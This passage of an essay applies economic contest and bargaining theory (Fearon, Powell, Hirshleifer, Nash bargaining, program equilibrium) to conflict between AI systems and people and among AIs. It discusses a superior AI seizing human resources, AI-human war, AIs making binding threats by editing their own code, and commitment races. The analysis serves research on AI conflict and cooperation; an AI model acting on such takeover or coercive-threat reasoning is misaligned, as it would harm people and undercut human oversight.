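Benson-Tilsen and Soares offered that rule in reply to Hall and Waser. Hall had relied partly on *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade, even if one is better at everything, by each concentrating on what it does relatively well. But a party can gain from trade and still gain more by taking everything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine a machine with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", which lets it gain far more by filling the human region with robotic laboratories than by trading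 with the people there. It would build the laboratories unless it had some incentive to hold back.

This answers Hall, but the comparison depends on how much an agent would gain by force, which the resource model takes as given. In a real conflict, that gain depends on how well the owner has prepared, which in turn depends on how likely the owner thinks an attack is.

### Paying to win

Economists including Gordon Tullock, Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas have studied *contests*, in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning something. *The theory of contests*, a survey, defines a contest by its contenders, their efforts, the prize, and a *contest success function* that turns efforts into chances of winning. Many of these models concern groups that compete for political favours. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* places such competition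 in a much broader category that includes battles, election campaigns, lawsuits and sibling rivalry.

Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 100, and that A spends *x* on winning it while B spends *y*. In the simplest contest, A wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected gain is

100 · x/(x + y) − x

A should keep adding effort until one more unit raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit. This happens when (x + y)² = 100y, so A's best reply to B is

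x = 10√y − y

| B's effort | A's best reply | A's chance of winning | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |

If B's effort is fixed at 1, A spends 9 and expects to gain 81. But if B expects A to spend 9, B does best to spend 21, which reduces A's expected gain to 21. The efforts are best replies to each other only when both sides spend 25. Each then expects to gain 25, and together they have spent half the value of the prize.

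Suppose that A could get 40 by trading. If A treats B's effort as fixed at 1, it expects to get 81 by force, so it chooses force. If A expects B to prepare as well as possible, it expects to get only 25 by force, so it trades. The rule that an agent trades only when trade gets it more than force would is correct in both cases, but we can't use it to predict what the agent will do without working out how the rival will respond.

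Additional rivals make the contest more wasteful. With ten identical contenders, each spends 9, so together they use up 90 of the 100.

The waste also depends on how effort affects the chance of winning. Hirshleifer compares contests that depend on the ratio of the two efforts, like the one above, with contests that depend on the difference between them. For example, A's chance of winning might be

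1 / (1 + e^(−0.03(x − y)))

An extra unit of effort then raises A's chance of winning by at most 0.75 percentage points. With a prize of 100, that is worth at most 0.75, so neither side makes any effort. In the ratio contest, they can't both stay idle, because even the smallest effort is certain to beat a rival that makes none.

### The paradox of power

Hirshleifer (1991) observes in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer or larger ones. This happens because the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting.

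For example, suppose A has 70 units of resources and B has 30. Each divides its resources between production and fighting, and they share everything they produce in proportion to their fighting efforts. In equilibrium, each puts 25 units into fighting. A produces 45 and B produces 5, and each gets half of the total, or 25. B uses five sixths of its resources to fight, while A uses just over a third. Fighting is attractive to B because A produces most of the output they fight over.

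Even a tiny rival can do fairly well under these rules. If A has 99 units and B has 1, B puts its one unit into fighting and A puts in 9. B then gets a tenth of the remaining 90, or 9 units.

The exception in Hirshleifer's account is a conflict that is sufficiently decisive, meaning that a modest lead in effort brings a large lead in results. Suppose A's share is

x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where a higher *m* makes fighting more decisive. The examples so far had *m* equal to 1. If *m* is 5 and the two sides again start with 70 and 30, B puts everything into fighting, A puts in about 38, and A gets about 76% of what is left. A started with 70% of the resources, so the richer side has now gained in relative terms.

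A machine much more powerful than humanity might therefore still have reason to trade, if people could make it lose enough in any attempt to seize resources. But if it could turn a small lead into complete victory, the paradox would give people little protection.

### The bargaining range

Contest models describe how hard rivals fight but usually leave out the decision to fight. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that political scientists usually model the decision to attack but not the cost of arming.

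The most influential of the political scientists' models comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fearon argued that to explain a war, one must also show what stopped the two sides from reaching an agreement. If fighting brings losses to both sides, both would do better to agree to the likely result without fighting. Scholars had often explained a war by showing that each side expected its gains to exceed its losses, which leaves open why they didn't settle.

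Let the resource be worth 1 in total, let *p* be A's chance of winning all of it, and let the costs of fighting be *c*_A for A and *c*_B for B. Fighting is then worth

- p − c_A to A
- 1 − p − c_B to B

Suppose they agree instead that A gets a share *x* and B gets the rest. A prefers this to fighting if *x* is more than p − c_A. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c_B, which means that *x* is less than p + c_B. Both therefore prefer peace for any share in the *bargaining range*

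p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range is c_A + c_B wide, which is the total the two sides save by not fighting. In the contest for a prize of 100, each side has an even chance of winning and spends 25. Any division that gives A between 25 and 75 is better for both than the contest.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling, that the two sides can divide the resource finely, and that there is a true probability that each side wins, even if they disagree about what it is. Fearon considers these assumptions fairly weak. If both sides dislike risk, they both prefer some agreements to fighting, even when fighting costs nothing.

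A bargaining range doesn't guarantee the weaker side a good deal. If A had a 95% chance of winning all 100 units of a resource and would use up 2 units in the fight, it would accept no less than 93, so B could keep at most 7. If A were certain to win and would use up nothing, B would have nothing to bargain with. The warning by Benson-Tilsen and Soares about a decisive strategic advantage therefore still applies, although people might lose their resources through a one-sided agreement instead of a war.

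### Bluffing about strength and resolve

Bargaining can fail because each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. In an example from Fearon, two parties are dividing $100, and either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. But if both are certain they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 gives both that much. With these costs, no division is better for both than fighting once each side puts its own chance of winning at 70% or more.

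Two sides can also agree about their chances of winning and still fight, because one doesn't know how much the other would lose by fighting. Suppose A has an even chance of winning 100 and would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. A thinks there is a 70% chance that B would lose 40 by fighting, and a 30% chance that B would lose only 10. A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

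| A's demand | B accepts if a fight would cost it | Chance of a fight | A's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 or 40 | 0% | 60 |
| 90 | 40 | 30% | 72 |

A does better by demanding 90, despite a 30% chance of a fight. If A knew B's cost of fighting, it would demand the most B would accept, either 60 or 90, and they would never fight.

Asking B for its cost wouldn't help A. If B's cost were 40, B would claim it was 10 so that A would demand 60 instead of 90, and A knows this. Fearon concludes that a lack of information can't explain a war unless the parties have some reason to hide or misrepresent what they know.

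To be believed, B has to do something it wouldn't do if fighting would harm it badly, such as mobilising troops. Such signals can raise the risk of war and may give away military secrets. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan might have ruined its plan of attack by revealing it.

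### Promises that nobody enforces

Bargaining can also fail when both sides know everything relevant, because one of them would have a reason to break the agreement later. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because someone who has been shot can't retaliate later.

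In the $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, so each side needs at least $55 to prefer not to attack, and no division of $100 gives both sides that much. Both would still prefer an even split to a fight if somebody could enforce it. Fearon doubts that many real first-strike advantages are this large, and thinks they more often make other problems worse by narrowing the range of stable agreements.

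Fearon thinks *preventive war*, in which a declining side attacks before its rival grows stronger, is more common in practice. Powell shows how large the change in power has to be to cause such a war. Suppose a resource yields 100 units a year and a war would permanently destroy 20% of this yield. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but will have a 60% chance from next year.

1. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of getting 80 a year, which is worth 56 a year on average.
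2. From next year, A could get an average of 48 a year by fighting, so it will accept no less. B can then keep at most 52.
3. This year A can offer B everything, or 100 units, but no more than that.

If B is patient, the one good year doesn't make up for getting 52 instead of 56 in every later year, so B attacks. In this example, B is patient enough to attack if it values each year's yield more than about 92% as much as the previous year's.

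Peace would be better for both. A could promise B 57 a year forever and keep 43, more than the 24 it can expect from a war today. But once A can get 48 by fighting, it has no reason to keep accepting 43, and B knows this in advance. Fearon emphasises that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack.

If A's chance rose only to 50%, it would demand 40 a year and leave B with 60, so B would not attack. For very patient sides, Powell's condition for war is

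Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction that war destroys. An increase of 0.3 with a *d* of 0.2 gives 0.24 on the left, which is enough for war. An increase of 0.2 gives 0.16, which is not. Speed matters too, because a slow rise gives the weaker side time to make large concessions before it becomes strong.

Powell finds the same mechanism in first-strike advantages, since a side that decides not to attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival.

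An agreement can also shift power itself. This matters especially for resources, since whoever receives them may use them to demand more. Fearon showed in 1996 that B would not fight at once to avoid a long series of growing demands if small concessions changed the balance of power only slightly. B may fight if a concession includes something, such as a mountain pass, that makes A's chance of winning jump. Powell finds that the size of jump needed for war depends on who sets the terms. If the side gaining ground sets them, any jump can lead to war between patient sides. If the side giving ground sets them, the jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or 25 percentage points when war destroys 20%.

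### Goods that cannot be divided

A throne, a holy site or a strategic pass may be impossible to split. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle, but doubts that it often does. The parties can usually compensate the loser with money or something else of value, or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to allocate construction contracts among families.

Powell goes further and argues that indivisible goods are another case of promises that nobody enforces. Suppose two sides have an even chance of winning a pass worth 100, and fighting would destroy 20% of its value. Each side can expect 40 from fighting and 50 from a coin toss for the pass, so both prefer the coin toss beforehand. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still get an average of 40 by fighting. An agreement better than fighting therefore exists even though the pass can't be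 divided, but the loser has a strong reason to break it.

### When keeping the peace is expensive

The range from 25 to 75 in the contest depends on an agreement saving both sides the effort of fighting. If each side has to stay armed to make sure the other keeps its word, they save much less.

Powell shows that the cost of deterrence can be a separate cause of war. Suppose two sides together spend 30% of their resources on deterring each other every year, and a war would destroy 20% of the resources forever but let the winner disarm. If both sides are patient enough, at least one prefers to fight. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to the US secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower apparently believed that deterrence would work, but doubted that the country could afford it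 forever.

This mechanism brings arming back into the theory of bargaining. It also makes it harder for the agent in the resource model to compare force with the value of trade, because the agent must first use resources to protect itself.

### War between people and AI systems

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to anticipate what others will do. Goldstein leaves out vastly stronger systems, because a side that can win while losing almost nothing has little reason to bargain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree with Goldstein about this extreme case.

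Goldstein expects the usual causes of war to be especially strong between systems of comparable strength. People would find it hard to estimate an AI system's chance of victory, since multiple-choice test scores are poor evidence of how it would fight and there have been no earlier wars to learn from. However, shared uncertainty doesn't prevent a settlement. If neither side has any idea who would win and both therefore put the odds at fifty-fifty, the bargaining range doesn't shrink.

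Goldstein recognises this and gives two reasons why the sides might disagree. They may analyse the same evidence differently, and people may be overconfident because they think of AI systems as obedient tools. Both reasons are plausible, but they go beyond Fearon's theory, in which rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. They are closer to the earlier worry that agents of different designs have no reason to share a prior.

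The argument about shifting power is stronger. AI capabilities tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI systems may speed up this improvement. People would then be the side losing power. Some possible compromises would also shift power. If people let an AI system improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger, and if it accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker.

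Under Powell's condition, a shift in power can explain a preventive war only if the declining side expects the war to destroy fairly little of what is at stake. If war would destroy half of it, Δ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible for a probability. Switching off an AI system early might destroy little, but a war against systems already spread through the world's computers and factories would probably destroy much more.

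Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or avoided certain weapons without a formal agreement, because both could recognise an obvious stopping point and both had something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore expect to gain from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

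Goldstein's suggestions include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, giving AI systems a physical territory, and giving them property and contract rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the proposal for rights in a law review article. They argue that present law leaves people and capable, misaligned AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by attacking. An AI system that can't own anything or enforce a contract has little to gain from peace and nothing a court could take away. With basic rights, it could profit from many small deals, and the threat of penalties could deter it from attacking.

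Salib and Goldstein restore part of Hall's argument, that AI systems might pay people to do lower-value tasks because the systems' own time would be worth more elsewhere. They improve on Hall by adding institutions that would make these deals enforceable. But courts can protect the deals only while somebody is strong enough to enforce court decisions against an AI system. If AI systems later became strong enough to ignore the courts, people would face the same problem as a declining state. Salib and Goldstein consider the related worry that AI systems would use their rights to gain power, and expect the incentives for peace to outweigh that risk.

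The same theory applies to states competing to develop AI. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that hidden information and unenforceable promises both raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, and that unenforceable promises are the more serious problem. A state that expected its rival to become overwhelmingly powerful within a year would be in B's position in the preventive war example.

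### Would better prediction prevent the fighting?

Jesse Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* examines whether *AGIs*, AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level, would avoid wasteful conflict because they could predict each other so well. Better prediction would help with hidden information. If A could work out that B would lose only 10 from the fighting itself, A would demand 60 instead of 90 and B would accept. An AGI could even let a rival inspect a copy of it, which no government can do.

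Clifton gives several reasons to expect hidden information to persist. AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves to be easier to understand. An agent that spends time becoming transparent may also fall behind its rivals. Resource-intensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight. And if an agent reveals a weakness to show that it is telling the truth, its rival may exploit that weakness.

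Agents can also fight because they make incompatible commitments. In the earlier example of the well, each agent might commit to pushing ahead because it thinks the other will probably give way. Clifton notes that being better at keeping commitments doesn't solve this problem, since each agent may have to commit before it knows what the other has done. A 2026 post, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that people can't.

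Some goals leave agents little to bargain over, however well they predict each other. In Fearon's $100 example, both parties prefer any division that gives each more than $30 to a fight. If both are spiteful, and each values a dollar lost by the other as much as 50 cents of its own, the range of shares that both prefer to fighting shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. If each cares as much about the other's losses as its own gains, the range disappears. Clifton considers extreme spite unlikely but warns that training could encourage milder forms, for example by rewarding agents for finishing ahead of their opponents instead of for how well they do.

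Prediction alone does not make promises binding. In the contest for a prize of 100, both sides can foresee that they will each spend 25, and both would prefer to split the prize without spending anything. But if either side expects the other to spend nothing, it can take the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, and predicting the other's behavior exactly doesn't remove that temptation.

Better information has also failed to prevent some wars. Powell points to Britain before the Second World War. At first its leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As they learned about his aims, they became convinced that he wanted more than they were willing to give, and war became more likely. Long civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, by which time the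 fighters usually knew each other's strength and tactics well.

Foresight can even cause a war. In the preventive war example, B attacks only because it correctly predicts that A's chance of winning will double. If B expected A's chance to stay the same, it would accept a peaceful division this year. By the time it discovered its mistake, it would no longer gain by fighting.

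## What must a model of bargaining between sophisticated agents specify?

Two agents that would both gain from peace still have to settle on one division out of the many they prefer to fighting. The resource model has no place for this problem, because only one party makes choices and only one utility function counts. A model of bargaining needs at least five more things:

- a utility function for each party, and its beliefs about the others
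- the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, and any threats that could move it
- what each party can verify about the others
- what each party can commit to, and when
- a rule or process that leads to one agreement

### Dividing a resource

Suppose A and B are dividing a resource of size 1, and A's share is *s*. A's utility is *s*. B's utility is √(1 − *s*), so each additional bit of the resource is worth less to B than the one before, and a quarter of the resource is worth half as much to B as all of it. If they don't agree, both get zero.

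Every division that uses up the whole resource is *efficient*, meaning that neither party could do better without the other doing worse. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among efficient agreements. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists four of the best known. Here u_A and u_B are the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d_A and d_B are their utilities if they disagree.

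The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains:

(u_A − d_A) · (u_B − d_B)

Here the product is s · √(1 − s). It is highest when 2(1 − s) = s, which gives A two thirds of the resource.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative in 1975. Let m_A and m_B be the most that each party could get from any agreement the other would accept. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the efficient agreement where the parties' gains are in the same proportion as their largest possible gains:

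(u_A − d_A) / (u_B − d_B) = (m_A − d_A) / (m_B − d_B)

Each party's largest possible gain is 1, so the two utilities must be equal. So s = √(1 − s), and A gets 0.618.

| Rule | What it requires | A's share | A's share after doubling B's utility function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total utility | 0.750 | 0 |
| Nash | Highest product of gains | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gains in proportion to the largest possible gains | 0.618 | 0.618 |
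| Egalitarian | Highest gain for whoever gains less | 0.618 | 0.828 |

Doubling B's utility function doesn't change how B ranks divisions or gambles, and it doesn't change the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The other two rules need a common scale for comparing the parties' utilities, and it is hard to see where two machines from rival developers would get one.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ in whether ruling out agreements that wouldn't have been chosen anyway can change the outcome. Suppose a law prevents A from getting more than 0.7. The Nash solution still gives A 0.667, because the law rules out only agreements that weren't selected before. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, the most A could get falls from 1 to 0.7, and its share falls from 0.618 to 0.497. One can reasonably argue that agreements nobody would have chosen shouldn't matter, or that the most a party could get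 is part of its claim, so two careful designers could easily choose different solutions.

### Offers and counter-offers

These rules pick out an agreement but don't explain how anyone reaches it. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a factor δ below 1. The party making an offer gives the other just enough that it accepts now instead of waiting to make a counter-offer.

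Let *x* be A's share when A makes the offer and *y* its share when B does. Then

y = δx and √(1 − x) = δ√(1 − y)

If the discount factor δ is 0.9, A gets 0.701 by going first and 0.631 if B goes first. If δ is 0.99, the two shares are 0.670 and 0.663. As the delay between offers shrinks, both shares approach two thirds, the Nash solution. If B's discount rate is twice A's, A's share instead approaches 0.8.

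This is the best argument for expecting the Nash solution in practice, but it depends on the details of the process. Each party must know the other's preferences and patience, expect the other to reason in the same way, and be unable to bind itself to refuse later offers. An agent that could commit to rejecting anything below 0.9 would get much more than two thirds, provided that B learned of the commitment in time.

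### Moving the disagreement point

The parties can also try to change what happens if they fail to agree. Suppose A could sabotage B's other property after a breakdown in talks, which would leave B at −0.5 and A at −0.1. The Nash solution now maximises

(s + 0.1) · (√(1 − s) + 0.5)

and A's share rises from 0.667 to 0.787. A gains from the threat even though carrying it out would hurt A too, and if they reach an agreement A never carries it out.

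B has to believe the threat, though, and it might not, because A has no reason to hurt itself once talks have failed. Nash dealt with this in 1953 by assuming that both parties choose their threats in advance and have to carry them out if talks fail. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the more general idea to Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1956 that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice". A model therefore has to specify what A can bind itself to do, whether B learns of it before deciding, and what threats B can make, since these might shift the division back in B's favour.

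### Two fair rules that don't fit together

Even without threats, fair-minded agents can fail to make a deal. Suppose A's designers build in the Nash solution and B's designers build in Kalai-Smorodinsky. A insists on 0.667 of the resource and B insists on 0.382. Their claims total about 1.05, so they make no deal and both get zero. If both had used the same rule, either rule would have given each agent a utility of at least 0.577.

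Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*. They consider companies that train negotiating systems separately and deploy them without first agreeing on the rules. In one of their examples, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. Going to Bach together is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, going to Stravinsky together is worth 2 to each, and they get nothing if they go to different concerts. Bach gives the highest total payoff, while Stravinsky gives the most to the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to choose the concert they both attend gives the highest product of expected payoffs, 4.5 compared with 4 for either concert.

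If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a fair coin toss would satisfy every impartial rule. The difficulty arises because the game is asymmetric, as competition for resources usually is.

Stastny and colleagues tested two kinds of learning agent. LOLA takes account of how its opponent learns. The other kind learned a cooperative policy from a chosen rule and punished departures from it. When agents from separate training runs were paired, they usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate. In asymmetric bargaining games, agents did slightly worse if they had trained on the same rule and much worse if they had trained on different ones. In one game, an agent mistook its partner's attempts to follow another impartial rule for cheating and punished them.

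They then gave agents a set of acceptable rules and let them switch when their partner seemed to be following a different one. Coordination then failed only if the two sets had no rule in common. But a flexible agent can end up with less. If A accepts either rule and B accepts only Kalai-Smorodinsky, they settle on 0.618 and A loses about 0.05 of the resource, so each agent would prefer the other to be the flexible one.

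### Commitment races

An agent can try to make the other side give way by first removing its own ability to do so. *The Commitment Races problem*, a 2019 forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, describes where this can lead when agents choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how the present situation came about. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. If two such agents play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

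For example, suppose two agents are dividing 100 units. Each can lock in a demand for 60 before learning what the other has done, or it can wait. An agent that waits accepts 40 if the other has locked in its demand. If both wait they split the resource evenly, and if both lock in they get nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the other agent locks in. Locking in is better than waiting if

60(1 − q) > 40q + 50(1 − q)

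which holds when *q* is below 20%. In the equilibrium where both agents behave alike, each locks in 20% of the time, and they both end up with nothing in 4% of cases.

More extreme demands make the agents lock in more often. If the demand is for 90, an agent that waits may get only 10, so it has little to lose by locking in. Each agent then locks in 80% of the time, both get nothing in 64% of cases, and the average result falls from 48 units each to 18.

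Kokotajlo points out that committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agent's commitment, regardless of their order in time. Skill at prediction can therefore hurt an agent as well as help it. An agent that correctly foresees the other's demand for 60 can only accept 40, while one that made no prediction might have committed in time. The agents have reason to commit before thinking things through, although both would be better off if neither did. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and when they meet years later they go to war.

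Some readers objected that intelligent systems would see this coming. Kokotajlo replied that a system faces the pressure to commit early while it still knows relatively little, so it might commit before it is wise enough to know better. Others pointed out that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system might be able to bind itself simply by changing its code and might be harder to retaliate against, and that such threats do happen among people, especially where no authority governs them.

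*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that a superintelligent system could escape the race by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster. That would still be valuable when the demands add up to, say, 105% of what is available. But if the parties lose little when their demands overlap, each has more reason to demand too much.

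The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, considered another remedy in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AI systems might each lock in a demand for 60% because it takes time to verify what the other has done. They could avoid this by promising to withdraw their demands if these prove incompatible. However, a rival that knew of this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so each system might still prefer an unconditional commitment.

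A commenter on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda expected smart agents to solve the problem by adopting a policy that makes threatening them unprofitable. The reply was that such a policy deters only rivals that know about it before they commit. A rival that committed earlier, expecting to meet someone more compliant, is already bound. This seems right, so intelligence alone doesn't solve the problem, and a model has to specify the order in which the agents learn and commit.

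### Programs that read each other's code

Commitments can also help agents cooperate if each can see the other's before acting. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Each program receives the others' source code and returns an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

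*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a simple program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. In the earlier version with a shared resource, where an agent that grabs alone gets 5, two agents that submit this program hold back and get 3 each. If A submits anything else, B's program grabs and A gets at most 1. Similar agents may also cooperate because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's, but here even an agent that rejects such reasoning should submit the program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in several earlier works, going back to 1984.

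The equilibrium is fragile. If B's developers rename one variable in its program, the two texts no longer match and both agents grab. Researchers have found two ways to make cooperation more robust.

Some programs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The programs' logical system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. The two programs don't need to have identical code. But Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

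The alternative is to run the other program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. The simulated opponent may also simulate the first program, but sooner or later one of the simulations cooperates outright, and every program above it copies that move. If ε is 5%, this takes 19 simulations on average. The program acts much like tit-for-tat within a single round. Against an agent that always grabs, it cooperates only 5% of the time, so that agent's average payoff is 1.2 instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

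*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs of these two kinds also cooperate with each other. Two developers could therefore choose different methods and still have their agents cooperate.

Simulation is harder with three players. If ε is 5% and each program simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation remain. Simulation-based programs can then support almost every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can, including some that require the shared sequence.

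All this requires agents to read each other's code accurately, to know that the code controls what the other does, and to be unable to change their own code afterwards. Even then, they have to choose among many equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this is 1. A could submit a program that grabs 60% of the time if B always holds back, and grabs every time otherwise. If B always holds back, A averages 4.2 and B averages 1.2, which is still better for B than 1. If B submits the mirror image of this program, both grab and get 1 each.

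*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) shows how beliefs can cause bargaining to fail even between agents who read each other's code perfectly. In its example, two people send AI assistants to schedule a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, a third is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Suppose each person expects the other's program to push for the other's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. Each then does best by choosing a program that always insists, so they never meet. A shared reflective oracle would prevent this by selecting an equilibrium for them, but rivals have no such oracle.

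### The same bargain with a cheaper conflict

Agents that can't agree on a division may still be able to agree on a less destructive way to disagree. In Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or not. Any country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies and the commissions face these payoffs:

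| | B demands | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| A demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country had an army, two conflicting demands would not lead to war, and each country would get 1 instead of −3. All other payoffs would be the same. The countries therefore jointly instruct their commissions not to raise an army, and to treat conflicting demands as if they were still worth −3.

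The commissions face the same table as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise nothing changes. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, and this one is safe because nobody has to estimate how likely war was. In the symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand a quarter of the time, so war would have broken out one time in sixteen. The instruction raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

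The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each instruction must also depend on the other country giving the matching one. Otherwise, a country that kept its army could exploit its neighbour. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an improvement exists is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method is fast for every large game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to an outsider who decides which game a group will play.

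It may be difficult to prove that a commission or an AI system really cares about conflicting demands as if they were a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for improvements that rely only on promises an observer can check afterwards. In their example, two countries claim a disputed seaway, each by sending its navy or making an announcement. Each gets 2 if both make announcements and −10 if both send navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

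Instead of acting directly, the countries write their choices on pieces of paper, turn them over and draw lots to decide what each will then do. Some of these lotteries include actions that neither country would normally take but that are worth more in total. As a result, each payoff *v* becomes 0.6v + 2:

| Choices on paper | Payoffs by default | Payoffs with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
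| One sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The new game has the same structure, so the countries should write down whatever they would otherwise have done, and neither can end up worse off on average. Nobody needs to inspect how either country makes decisions. But the payoff of −4 comes from a coin toss between sharing the seaway peacefully and fighting a war. An observer could easily check whether the countries fought as promised, but both would want to break that promise, and most courts would want them to break it too.

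The parties may also have many possible improvements to choose from, and having to agree on one could restart the original argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this with programs that renegotiate. Each program works out the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, names a set of better outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions, each player is willing to include enough outcomes to guarantee every player at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the scheduling example that minimum is 1 each, so the two people at least get the third slot.

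This guarantee protects the players from destruction but not from a bad deal. When A and B divide a resource and disagreement gives both zero, the worst efficient outcome for either player is also zero, so the guarantee adds nothing. It helps only when conflict is worse than giving in completely, as it would be for B if A's sabotage left B at −0.5. The guarantee also requires each player to be sure that the others won't punish its willingness to renegotiate.

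The other problem is that parties may demand more once they know that conflict will do little harm, much as insured drivers may take more risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to raise its demands. Exactly how they would check this is an open question.

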